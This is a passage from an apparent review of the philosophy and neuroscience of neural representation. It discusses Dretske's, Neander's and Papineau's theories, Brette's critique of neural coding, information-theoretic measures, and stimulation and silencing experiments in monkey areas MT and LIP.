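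In Dretske's theory, a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function, and its function depends on its history. An experimenter who has trained a rat knows much of this history, so they could call it a mistake if C became active in the dark. Nobody knows nearly as much about how a person's temporal lobe came to distinguish bottles from houses.

Even the rat's training leaves some doubt about what C represents. In *Building Belief* (1990), Stich describes a box in which the experimenter closes a single switch that turns on the light and connects the lever to the food supply. During training, C therefore indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed the switch, and that pressing the lever will bring food. Suppose the experimenter then turns on the light with the food disconnected. C is mistaken if it represents that food is available, but not if it represents that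 the light is on.

Dretske's best answer may be one he gave in 1983. He asked why a child who learns the word "water" has not learned a word for oxygen atoms, which all water contains. If we test the child with air or rust, which also contain oxygen, the child will not call them water. By the same reasoning, C represents the light if the rat presses whenever the light is on, whatever the experimenter does to the switch and the food. This test determines content by what the state responds to, an approach Neander developed further.

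### Input or output

Neander's informational teleosemantics is a theory of perception, not of beliefs or desires. According to Martinez's review of Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, its central principle is that a perceptual state R represents C if the system has the function of producing R in response to C, because of the features that make it C. Her main example is a group of neurons in the toad's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, that help the toad catch prey. These neurons respond to small, dark, moving things whether or not they are nutritious, so Neander concludes that the neurons represent something small, dark and moving, not food.

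Papineau and Millikan would look at what the toad does with the signal. Millikan argues that functions are effects, so a representation's function must be what it does for its consumer. Neander replies that something can have the function of doing one thing *in response to* another. For example, many animals benefit from producing melatonin when the light fades, but would not benefit from producing it at random. Martinez notes that Millikan had already recognised such functions in her example of the chameleon. He also doubts that they settle the dispute, because melatonin could have the function of making an animal sleepy at night without having the function of carrying information about the time.

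Suppose a toad snaps at a small dark pellet. On an output-based theory, the toad's visual system has misrepresented the pellet as prey or food. On Neander's theory, it has correctly represented something small, dark and moving, which happens to be inedible. Defenders of both theories can agree about every neuron involved. Neander argues for her version mainly because it suits explanations of how the visual system processes information. Her argument is convincing for those explanations, but an explanation of why snapping is worthwhile could still use a different content, much as Papineau's 2003 view allowed for the frog.

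Neander also has to explain why the toad's neurons don't represent the light that reaches its eyes. She argues that they have the function of responding to small moving things *by* responding to light, but not the reverse. Martinez objects that she sometimes bases content on what the toad can discriminate, and by the data processing inequality, the neurons carry at least as much information about the light as about the object that reflected it. He adds that what counts as the cause depends on the context. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959) described the frog's visual system as "a system for detecting an accessible bug".

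The theories differ more clearly about the bacteria. On Papineau's theory, their magnetic state would represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because swimming that way keeps them alive only if such water is there. On Neander's theory, it would presumably represent the direction of the magnetic field, because the field turns the magnets and the oxygen-free water doesn't. Dretske doesn't require a state to be caused by what it indicates, so his theory allows either content.

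False alarms are harder for Dretske's view to explain. If an eagle was present for only 50 of the vervets' 1,000 eagle calls, then on the strict definition the call has never indicated an eagle, so it could not have been selected for indicating one. Fodor raised a general form of this problem. If indication has to be perfect, a state cannot be mistaken until learning or selection is over, and real learning has no such end point.

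Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* describes a more flexible version of Dretske's theory. A state that occurs in response to both cows and horses indicates only "cow or horse". But if it leads someone to fetch a milking stool, and this succeeds only when the animal is a cow, the state acquires the function of indicating cows. On this version, the vervets' call could mean "eagle", but only because success determines the content, which brings the theory close to Papineau's.

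### What a neuroscientist would need to measure

| Theory | What determines content | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what the state indicated when it gained control of behaviour | correlations during learning, and whether the state's control of behaviour developed because of them |
| Neander | what the system has the function of producing the state in response to | responses to features varied one at a time, in normal and damaged systems |
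| Papineau and Millikan | the condition under which the consumer's response succeeds | what responds to the state, what it does, and when this helps |

To apply Neander's theory to an orientation-tuned cell, an experimenter would mostly study the pathway from the eye. They could vary brightness, texture and object boundaries separately to find out which of them makes the cell fire. Decoding can help if the stimuli separate these features. On Papineau's theory, the same experiment would be only a first step, because the content would still depend on what later areas do with the firing.

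Dretske's theory requires evidence about both what a state indicates and what it causes. One could raise two groups of animals with the same images but reward them for responding to different features, then test whether the same cells came to control different movements. A decoder might recover both features from both groups even if the cells had been recruited to indicate a different feature in each. Functions that come from evolution have no training record, so the evidence would have to come from what the cells do now and from comparisons with other species.

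### Do these philosophers support the neuroscientists' demand?

Gauthier and Ivanova say that a claim about representation must specify a producer, a consumer and the consumer's task. Papineau's theory supports much of this, especially the need to identify a consumer and its task. Dretske's theory supports the requirement that the state do something for the animal, but holds that the state's content comes from what it indicates. Neither theory requires everything on Gauthier and Ivanova's list, and both add a requirement that is not on it, a history of selection or learning.

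These theories concern what gives a state its content, not what counts as evidence for that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such theories to chemistry, since people could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of. Similarly, a neuroscientist might have good evidence that a state represents orientation without knowing everything that makes this true. Decoding could be part of that evidence. If one already knows that an animal has learned to respond to a light, finding activity that indicates the light narrows the search for the state that represents it. Papineau and Dretske therefore do not support Gauthier and Ivanova's stronger claim that talk of representation is meaningless without the details, but they do support the weaker claim that such talk implies something about function that a decoding result leaves out.

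Rupert notes that Dretske thought his approach was valuable for explaining everyday talk of beliefs and desires, not for cognitive science. His theory may also apply to cells and voxels, but since he proposed it for beliefs, we can't assume that it does.

Neither Dretske's theory nor Papineau's requires specifying an algorithm. Dretske wrote that how a child comes to identify birds is, as far as he was concerned, "a miracle". Lockery and Stich say that the physical details of how learning connects C to a movement are immaterial to Dretske's theory, as long as C's indication explains why the connection formed. Papineau's theory also doesn't make content depend on the steps by which the producer arrived at a state. Two brains could therefore represent the same thing by different procedures. These theories don't justify Gauthier and Ivanova's call for models that specify a mechanism, which they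 make because they want to know what computation the brain performs as well as what its states represent.

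## The proposal to give up talk of neural codes or representations

Papineau and Dretske both assume that some brain states represent things, and try to explain how. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette 2018) instead responds to the problems with decoding by arguing that neuroscientists should stop thinking of neural activity as a code. Brette accepts that neurons respond differently to different stimuli, but concludes that the coding metaphor "cannot provide a valid basis for theories of brain function". The article drew 27 commentaries, which Brette answered in *Neural coding* (2019).

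### From correlation to code

In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) summarise Brette's view that a code must correspond to something, represent that thing, and affect the system that uses it. Brette accepts that neural activity corresponds to stimulus features, as tuning experiments usually show, but denies that it meets the other two requirements.

Brette accepts "this neuron encodes orientation" as a literal description of an experiment when it only summarises a tuning curve. He objects when researchers go on to say that later areas "read" or "decode" the neuron's activity. An experimenter's decoder turns brain activity back into an orientation, whereas the brain turns it into more activity and eventually into movement. The brain therefore decodes only metaphorically, and Brette asks what exactly the metaphor means.

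Brette gives the example of cells in the heart that fire faster when someone runs. One could predict running speed from their firing rate, but it would be odd to say that they encode it. Two of the commentators, Schultz and Gava, agree that this would not be a reasonable analysis. Yet they define neural codes as rules that relate sensory events to neuronal activity, and Brette replies that this definition does not explain what is wrong with the analysis. Papineau's theory can explain this. A faster heartbeat helps when the muscles need more oxygen, whatever the cause, so the firing might represent that need but not running speed.

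Brette allows talk of codes in a few cases. Light has to become a biological signal before an animal can respond to it, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain. It makes sense to ask how much noise or redundancy such a channel has. He doubts that such talk extends to categories such as "tree", which the mind may construct rather than receive as a message from the world.

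### What the experimenter knows and the neuron does not

An experimenter who decodes orientation from a neuron's spike count relies on knowing that the stimulus was a bar, and often on knowing its contrast. Brette points out in a blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, that the animal does not know the experimental protocol. A huge number of other stimuli could have produced the same spike count.

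Suppose that the idealised neuron tuned to 0 degrees, from the discussion of mutual information, responds less strongly when the contrast is low:

| Contrast | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | strong | weak | none | weak |
| low | weak | none | none | none |

If every line has high contrast, the best possible decoder identifies the orientation on 75% of trials. If half the lines have low contrast, its accuracy falls to 50%, because a weak response might now come from a low-contrast line at 0 degrees or a high-contrast one at 45 or 135. Giving the decoder the experimenter's record of the contrast on each trial raises its accuracy to 62.5%, an improvement that the neuron's response alone cannot provide.

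The obvious reply is that the brain has many neurons. A faint line at 0 degrees and a clear line at 45 degrees produce different patterns across a population, even if they affect one cell identically. Brette answers that something must still determine what a list of numbers stands for, just as it must for a single number. This is true, but it is a different objection. A population can remove the ambiguity about contrast, and whether it does is a question for experiments.

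The context can also change inside the animal. Brette cites a 2013 review by Gilbert and Li, who report that the tuning of V1 neurons depends on the task an animal is performing. They suggest that higher areas instruct V1 to perform a particular calculation, then interpret the signal it returns as the result. Brette asks what happens if several areas send conflicting instructions. Many sensory neurons also adapt, firing less when a stimulus stays the same. Researchers sometimes say that adaptation lets a neuron transmit more information, but a consumer of its signal could benefit only by taking the change in the code into account. Brette wants evidence that the organism does this. That seems a fair demand, and experiments on the consumer could meet it.

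### Representations without codes

Brette also argues that a code needs a reader who already knows what it stands for. If that reader is another part of the brain, we have to explain how that part represents the code's meaning, which leads to a regress. Papineau avoids the same regress by appealing to what the consumer does, and Brette's solution is similar. Brette favours what another commentator, Paul Cisek, calls "pragmatic representations", meaning activity that "doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". For Papineau, however, activity that guides an action can also describe the world, truly or falsely.

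Brette's explanation of the stretch reflex does not use codes. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. He thinks it is enough to show that the neurons and the muscle together form a system that returns to a stable state. One could also say that the first neuron encodes the amount of stretch and the second subtracts it from a target.

Brette does not think that all behaviour works like this. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes towards the source. The sound has already stopped, so the cat cannot find the source by turning until the sound is equally loud in both ears. Its behaviour depends on where the source is, and Brette is willing to call this a representation. Several commentators took him to reject representations altogether, while others complained that he had kept them. He blames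 the confusion on the assumption that a representation must be a code.

### Gears and a car park

Brette objects that the coding metaphor treats causation in the brain as a one-way sequence in which a stimulus produces a code, another area decodes it, and a response follows. But brains are full of loops, and an animal's movements change what it senses next. He compares this sequence to a bureaucracy in which each official reads a form, fills in another and passes it on. Reading a form doesn't alter it, and how long it sits on a desk makes no difference, whereas neurons affect one another continuously and their timing matters.

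Barack and Jaegle defend explaining a system by dividing it into parts with different functions. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, although the goals these functions serve belong to the whole animal. They see no reason to treat parts of the brain differently. They also argue that one-way relations between pairs of elements are compatible with loops in the system as a whole, and that models built from discrete steps approximate continuous behaviour well, including speech and robot movement.

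Brette replies with an arrangement of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn, but all three together are stuck, so studying pairs in isolation would not explain why the machine fails. The example is less damaging to Barack and Jaegle than it looks, because the failure follows from facts about pairs. Touching gears must turn in opposite directions, which three gears cannot all do at once. The explanation requires knowing how each pair behaves and having a complete list of which gears touch. Decoding does not provide the equivalent of either for the brain.

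He uses another example to argue that even intervention may not be enough. An office car park has ten spaces for twelve employees. People who arrive early find a space, and any one employee who decides to come earlier will find one too. The boss concludes that employees who complain should get up earlier. But if everyone did, two would still have nowhere to park. An experimenter who changed everyone's arrival time at once would discover this. The example is therefore a reason to be cautious about changing one component at a time, but not to distrust intervention in general.

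### Reading a model into the brain

Jon Gauthier criticised the decoding of word meanings in a 2018 paper with Ivanova, but he defends representations against Brette. In *From mental representations to neural codes* (2019), Gauthier, Loula and colleagues call representation and computation "the best tools we have for explaining intelligent behavior". They propose to test candidate representations against several kinds of data at once, from patterns of behaviour to neural activity. According to Brette, they start with the task an organism solves, look for models that can solve it, and conclude that neural codes "must implement" the representations in the models the evidence supports.

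Brette objects to the word "must". A model that predicts behaviour supports the claim that an animal behaves *as if* it used certain representations, but it does not show that the brain contains them. He takes this distinction from Rahnev's commentary on the theory that the brain performs Bayesian statistics. People may make nearly optimal guesses without neurons that calculate probabilities.

In his commentary, Gallistel makes a similar inference about animals that navigate by the sun. If food is due east (90 degrees) and the sun is in the south-east (135 degrees), an animal flying towards the food must keep the sun 45 degrees to its right. Gallistel says its brain must subtract one angle from the other. But on a familiar route, an animal that had learned where to keep the sun at each time of day would behave the same way without subtracting.

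Brette thinks research on hearing shows how a model can mislead. A high-pitched sound from one side is louder in the nearer ear, and mammals use the difference to locate it. Researchers therefore expected to find neurons that calculate the difference, and they found some in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem. For decades the standard view was that these cells subtract one ear's signal from the other's. In 2018, Franken and others found that experimenters had mistakenly been recording from local cells. The experimenters had missed the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas, because those neurons respond only briefly to sounds from one side.

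This is a good example of successful tuning measurements in cells that did not send the signal onwards. But it does not refute Gauthier and colleagues, because they want neural as well as behavioural evidence, and more neural evidence exposed the mistake. Their method has a different weakness, which is that several models may pass both tests if the neural evidence is only that a model's internal states correlate with brain activity, as several language networks did with Pereira and colleagues' scans.

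### What researchers mean by "represent"

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of what neuroscientists are willing to say, whereas Brette's argument is about what they ought to say. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. In total, 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, Favela and Machery analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

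All participants read four scenarios about experiments that recorded the brain's response to pictures such as faces and houses. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), they rated whether the activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. In the last scenario, they rated whether the activity had done so wrongly.

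| What the scenario varied or described | Answers about "represents" |
|---|---|
| response of a single neuron or of a whole brain area | very little difference |
| area responds only to faces, or also to houses | psychologists agreed more for faces only; no significant difference for neuroscientists |
| correlation alone, or also a role in a wider network | no significant difference |
| area that responds to faces responds once to a house | neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

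A large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. Yet in the first three scenarios, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

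Favela and Machery interpret this as uncertainty about what a representation is. Another explanation for the first scenario is that someone who accepts Papineau's theory has no reason to agree or disagree until they know what the activity is used for. The scenario about a wider network was meant to supply that information, and it made no significant difference, which supports Favela and Machery's interpretation. But belonging to a face-recognition network is only weak evidence about what the network does with the signal. Respondents' refusal to call one response to a house a misrepresentation is also hard to interpret, because they may have thought the response was noise.

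Favela and Machery suggest either reforming the concept of representation or eliminating it, without choosing between them. A reformed concept would specify how a representation depends on what it represents and how the brain uses it. It would also distinguish representations from natural signs such as tree rings, which cannot misrepresent. Elimination would mean restating the results of neuroscience in terms of causes, information and the dynamics of neural activity. They think this could have drawbacks or be impracticable, although the mathematical tools exist.

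In *Peeling the onion of brain representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) also describe both options. One can treat the brain as a dynamical system and avoid the word "representation", or one can keep the word. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they think the word implies that later neurons use the information. Experiments can test whether those neurons use it, which is a good reason to keep the word.

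### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, attempt a reform of this kind. They cite Favela and Machery's survey as evidence of uncertainty, but argue that neuroscientists already agree implicitly about which findings are relevant. They sort these findings into four dimensions. Let s be the feature of interest, n some other feature and r the neural response. Three of the dimensions then have formulas:

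Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Of the variation in the response that remains once s is known, invariance is the share that n does not explain.

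The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for it because use is causal, and statistical measures alone cannot establish causation.

When all the lines have high contrast, the idealised neuron has a sensitivity to orientation of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a specificity of 1.5/1.5 = 1. When half the lines have low contrast, its sensitivity falls to 0.33 and its specificity to 0.47. Its invariance to contrast is 0, because contrast explains all the variation that orientation does not. The neuron is the same in both experiments, so these values depend on the stimuli as well as the neuron. Brette makes much the same point about tuning, and Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures always depend on the experimental setup.

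Better stimuli can separate features that usually coincide, such as the colour and ripeness of an apple in one of Pohl and colleagues' examples, but they will not show which feature the brain uses. In the three-unit system that can control either a safe or a light, the units' sensitivity is 1 for both AND and XOR. Their specificity is 0.41 for AND and 0.5 for XOR, so XOR scores slightly higher even in the safe, which uses AND. The safe and the light differ only in functionality, because sensitivity, specificity and invariance depend only on the inputs and the units, which are the same in both.

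### Orientation in the primary visual cortex

Pohl and colleagues use orientation in V1 as one example. A decoder that identifies orientation better than chance shows that V1's sensitivity to orientation is above zero. The decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on that sensitivity, because a better decoder might extract more information.

Decoding accuracy is a poor measure of specificity. Gauthier and Ivanova want to use encoding models to measure the share of a region's activity that a model explains, which is close to specificity.

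Decoding can help with the question of invariance. Some V1 cells respond to a grating in the same way wherever its stripes fall, but the height of a cell's tuning curve changes with contrast. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Berens and others, which found that one can still decode orientation from a population of V1 neurons regardless of contrast. This answers Brette's objection for contrast, since the population's activity contains the information needed to read out orientation. But the activity of the individual neurons still changes with contrast, even though the decoder's output does not. Pohl and colleagues say researchers still need to investigate how later areas read orientation from V1.

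A decoder that predicts only the stimulus provides no evidence of functionality, but one that predicts behaviour comes closer to doing so. Pohl and colleagues describe a study in which monkeys reported an orientation by moving their eyes. Activity in single V1 neurons predicted the reports better than chance, even when the stimulus contained no oriented signal. In another study, a neural network used the activity of many V1 neurons to predict how monkeys would classify an orientation, even across repeated presentations of the same stimulus.

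Pohl and colleagues take these results to suggest that random fluctuations in V1 cause the animals' choices. But a decoder might predict the choice from V1 because the choice had already affected V1. Pohl and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Wilming and others, in which motor activity reflecting a person's choice fed back into early visual areas. They accept that observational data cannot exclude hidden causes, and regard experiments that change the neural activity directly as much stronger evidence.

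## Does the brain use the information a decoder finds?

The case for the decoder's dictum relies on treating a linear decoder as a stand-in for the part of the brain that responds to the activity next. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* objects that these are different receivers in the sense of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal travels from a transmitter along a channel to a receiver. The experimenter is the receiver when decoding a brain scan, but when the brain uses a signal, the receiver is another part of the brain, which has its own inputs and its own way of responding to them.

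The paper compares this to a thermostat in which a temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater stays on as long as current flows. In another, each burst of current switches the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. In a third, the heater responds only to the precise timing of pulses. Measuring the current in the wire would not reveal which design the thermostat has, because the designs differ in how the heater responds to the current.

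The neurons that receive a brain area's activity also have access to less of it than a decoder does. A decoder can combine voxels from all of V1, whereas neurons in V2, the next stage, each sample only a small patch of V1. The pattern across V1 that makes decoding succeed may therefore not be available to any V2 neuron, although later areas might be able to combine more of it.

Maps in the visual cortex are another example. Neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so an experimenter can see where an object is from where the activity is. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain receives only signals, which carry no information about which cells lie side by side. The paper describes a patient, DF, who still has a normal map in V1 but is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to one another. An experimenter could read these relations off the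 map more easily than DF can report them.

The paper calls what an experimenter can recover "potential information" and what the brain uses "actual information". Mutual information is well defined whether or not anything responds to the signal, so it seems better to say that unused activity carries unused information than to say it carries none. With either wording, only evidence about the effects of the activity can show whether the brain uses the information.

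### Comparing decoding with behaviour

The easiest effect to observe is behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only Some Spatial Patterns of fMRI Response Are Read Out in Task Performance*, scanned people who were judging which of three categories a shape belonged to. Ritchie and colleagues report that a decoder could recover the category from both the retinotopic cortex (the early visual areas that contain maps of the visual field) and the lateral occipital cortex (a later area involved in recognising objects).

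If people use the decoded patterns to make their judgments, the patterns should be clearer when people answer correctly. Williams and colleagues found this only in the lateral occipital cortex, where the decoder recovered the category on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. In the retinotopic cortex, the decoder did equally well whether or not the person was right.

This is evidence that the patterns in the lateral occipital cortex are closer to the ones that guide the response, but much weaker evidence that the brain does not use the information in the retinotopic cortex. The retina would presumably also show no difference between correct and incorrect trials, even though nobody could do the task without it. If most mistakes arise after the early visual areas, activity in those areas will look the same on correct and incorrect trials.

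*Fast Feature- and Category-Related Parafoveal Previewing Support Free Visual Exploration* (2024) made a similar comparison using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond precision. A decoder could identify the colour of the picture someone was looking at on both correct and incorrect trials. It did better on correct trials for only part of the time that colour was decodable, from 65 to 80 and from 90 to 145 milliseconds.

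Ritchie and colleagues do not think that showing neural activity predicts behaviour is enough to establish what the activity represents. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, which they attribute to the influence of early processing on the later processing that determines behaviour. A region may also contain information that reliably correlates with the information the brain uses, but in a format that no later area can use until it is transformed. In both cases the link with behaviour is real, but it does not show that later areas read the decoded feature from this region.

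They are more hopeful about a method that predicts how long people take to respond. A linear decoder normally reports only which side of its boundary a pattern falls on. One can also calculate how far the pattern is from the boundary:

d = |w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ − b| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The prediction comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of how people choose between two options using noisy evidence. In this model, an observer, like a decoder, compares the evidence with a boundary, and a natural extension is that evidence close to the boundary leads to slow responses. If the activity patterns serve as the evidence, people should categorise objects faster when their patterns lie farther from the decoder's boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and others found this relationship in two studies, using fMRI and MEG.

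A psychological model specifies in advance how the arrangement of the patterns should affect the response, which is an advantage over correlating accuracy with behaviour. The decoder learns only the categories, so its training does not guarantee that it will predict response times. Ritchie and colleagues argue that when it does predict them, it is implausible that the information is present but in an unusable format, since the prediction comes from the format. But they do not consider the existing results sufficient.

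One reason for caution is that the stimulus could affect both the neural pattern and the response time. An object that is hard to make out may produce an indistinct pattern in many brain areas and a slow response, even if some of those areas contribute nothing to the decision. Comparing repeated presentations of the same picture would rule out this explanation, but the person's alertness could still affect both the pattern and the response.

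### Information about both the stimulus and the choice

One can ask how much of the information in neural activity concerns both the stimulus and the choice, instead of testing a decoder's output against behaviour. Along these lines, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017), propose to redefine the neural code as the features of neural activity that carry sensory information the animal uses to guide its behaviour.

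They point out that activity can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without helping the animal to choose correctly. Suppose an animal has to turn towards a sound, which comes from the left or the right equally often. A neuron fires early for sounds on the left and late for sounds on the right. Its number of spikes depends only on which way the animal is already inclined to turn, and later areas respond to that number but not to the timing. The neuron's activity can then carry one full bit of information about the sound and one full bit about the choice, yet the animal does no better than guessing.

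Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define a measure that is zero in this case. They call it intersection information. For a stimulus S, a neural response R and a choice C, it is

I_II(S; R; C) = min{SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C})}

SI stands for shared information. SI(C : {S; R}) is the information about the choice that one could get from either the stimulus or the response alone. SI(S : {R; C}) is the information about the stimulus that one could get from either the response or the choice alone. Intersection information is defined as the smaller of the two because the stimulus and the response can share information about the choice even when the response carries no information about the stimulus. Intersection information cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. In the example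 of the sound, the stimulus and the choice share no information, so intersection information must be zero.

Intersection information also does better than specificity on the three-unit safe. If all four input pairs are equally frequent, it is 0.81 bits for AND, which the safe uses, and 0.31 bits for XOR, which the safe does not use. XOR scores above zero because it is correlated with AND (the safe never opens when XOR is 1). A positive value therefore does not prove that anything uses the feature, although comparing features can help.

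Pica and colleagues applied the measure to two sets of recordings. The first came from 299 neurons in the somatosensory cortex of rats that were using their whiskers to tell textures apart. For these neurons, they compared the timing of spikes with the rate of spikes. The rats were right about 77% of the time, and the analysis depended on their errors, because if an animal never made a mistake, its choices would be indistinguishable from the stimuli. The second set came from mice that turned left or right in a virtual-reality maze to report where a sound came from. It covered the auditory cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, which links the senses to movement.

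| Recording | Information about the stimulus | Information about the choice | Intersection information |
|---|---|---|---|
| rats, spike timing | 9.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| rats, spike rate | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| mice, auditory cortex | 10.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| mice, posterior parietal cortex | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The figures are averages in thousandths of a bit. In the rats, timing and rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture, so stimulus information alone would give an experimenter no reason to prefer either. But timing carried more than twice as much intersection information. In the mice, the two areas did not differ significantly in their information about the sound, but intersection information was 73% of the stimulus information in the parietal cortex and only 24% in the auditory cortex.

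These comparisons address the right question, but they are still correlations. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish activity that transmits sensory information to behaviour from activity that only accompanies this transmission. *MINT*, a software toolbox published in 2025, describes intersection information as the sensory information "read out to inform behavior". That description is justified only if other evidence shows that the recorded neurons affect the choice.

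### Stimulating area MT

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from the motion area V5/MT+, usually called the middle temporal area (MT) in monkeys. Neurons there that respond most strongly to similar directions of motion are grouped in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes several experiments in which monkeys watched a display of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest appearing at random positions. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and the experimenters made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together.

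Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated a small cluster of MT neurons with a weak electric current on a random half of the trials. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field the cluster responded to, and moved them either in the cluster's preferred direction or in the opposite one. If later areas use these neurons' firing as evidence of motion in the preferred direction, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often.

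They tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30 of them. At 29 of the 30, the monkey's choices shifted towards the preferred direction. If each effect had been equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would happen about three times in a hundred million. The effects could be large. At one site, the current had the same influence as making an additional 7.7% of the dots move together in the preferred direction. At another site, the equivalent figure was 20.1%.

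Several details count against other explanations. In one case, the experimenters stimulated two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart whose neurons preferred opposite directions, and the monkey's choices shifted in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not respond to. The positions of the lights also varied widely between experiments, so the current probably did not simply trigger an eye movement.

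Stimulation provides better evidence than a lesion about what the activity represents. Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The monkeys then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction, but could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. However, the researchers note that MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that processes the motion. Panzeri and colleagues call a population with this role permissive, and one that provides the sensory information for the task instructive. Nonspecific drive could explain the effect of the lesion, but not why stimulation favours one direction at one site and the opposite direction a quarter of a millimetre away.

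The experiment therefore provides much of the evidence that Gauthier and Ivanova find missing from decoding. It shows that some consumer responds to the firing of these neurons, and that its response is appropriate to motion in their preferred direction. In this case, the tuning curve was a good guide to how the brain uses the neurons.

Even in MT, a tuning curve is not always a good guide to what information the brain uses. Many MT neurons are tuned to depth as well as direction. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004) reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging only direction. The size of the effect on their judgments depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to depth. Two sites from which a decoder could recover direction equally well might therefore contribute differently to the animal's judgment.

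Stimulation can also provide evidence about how later areas use the signal. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys respond as soon as they were ready. Stimulating MT neurons sped up choices of the neurons' preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one. Ditterich and colleagues concluded that the brain treats MT activity as evidence for one direction and against the other. If evidence for each direction accumulated independently, there would be no obvious reason for the opposite choices to slow down.

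### Silencing area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed an even better candidate for making such decisions. While a monkey watches the dots, the firing rate of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. One would expect this of neurons that add up the evidence from MT until there is enough to decide.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared the two areas in a similar task. They measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so an experimenter who decoded the choice to find the source of the decision would pick LIP.

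Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for several hours. They used electrodes to check that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the monkeys towards either side. LIP seemed to make almost no difference to the choice, even though its activity predicted the choice best.

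The muscimol in LIP did affect the monkeys' behavior in another task, in which they freely chose which of two targets to look at. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9 percentage points less often on average, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018), silencing LIP while two monkeys chose freely between targets with either their eyes or a hand mainly affected the choices made with the eyes. LIP thus contributes to where a monkey looks, even if it does not compute which way the dots are moving.

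The choice signal in LIP may be feedback, as it may be in V1, or a product of extensive training, as Katz and colleagues suggest. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that choice probabilities in general may reflect feedback. To separate feedback from a real contribution, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) compared choice signals in MT and V4 before and after silencing the local neurons, since any signal that survives must come from elsewhere.

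In earlier experiments, by contrast, electrical stimulation of LIP had slightly biased monkeys' choices and changed their response times. Katz and colleagues reply that a current can also activate areas connected to LIP, so LIP itself might not have caused the effect. They also considered whether other areas might have taken over while LIP was silent, but they found no sign that performance improved within or between sessions. Silencing had no clear effect even when both targets were on the side that depends most on the silenced area.

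Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find such an improvement. They silenced a volume of cortex about one and a half times as large, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. This bias gradually faded and had almost disappeared by the five hundredth trial. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

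The neurons stayed silent throughout, so the recovery must have come from elsewhere in the brain. The recovery was also specific to the task, since two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment.

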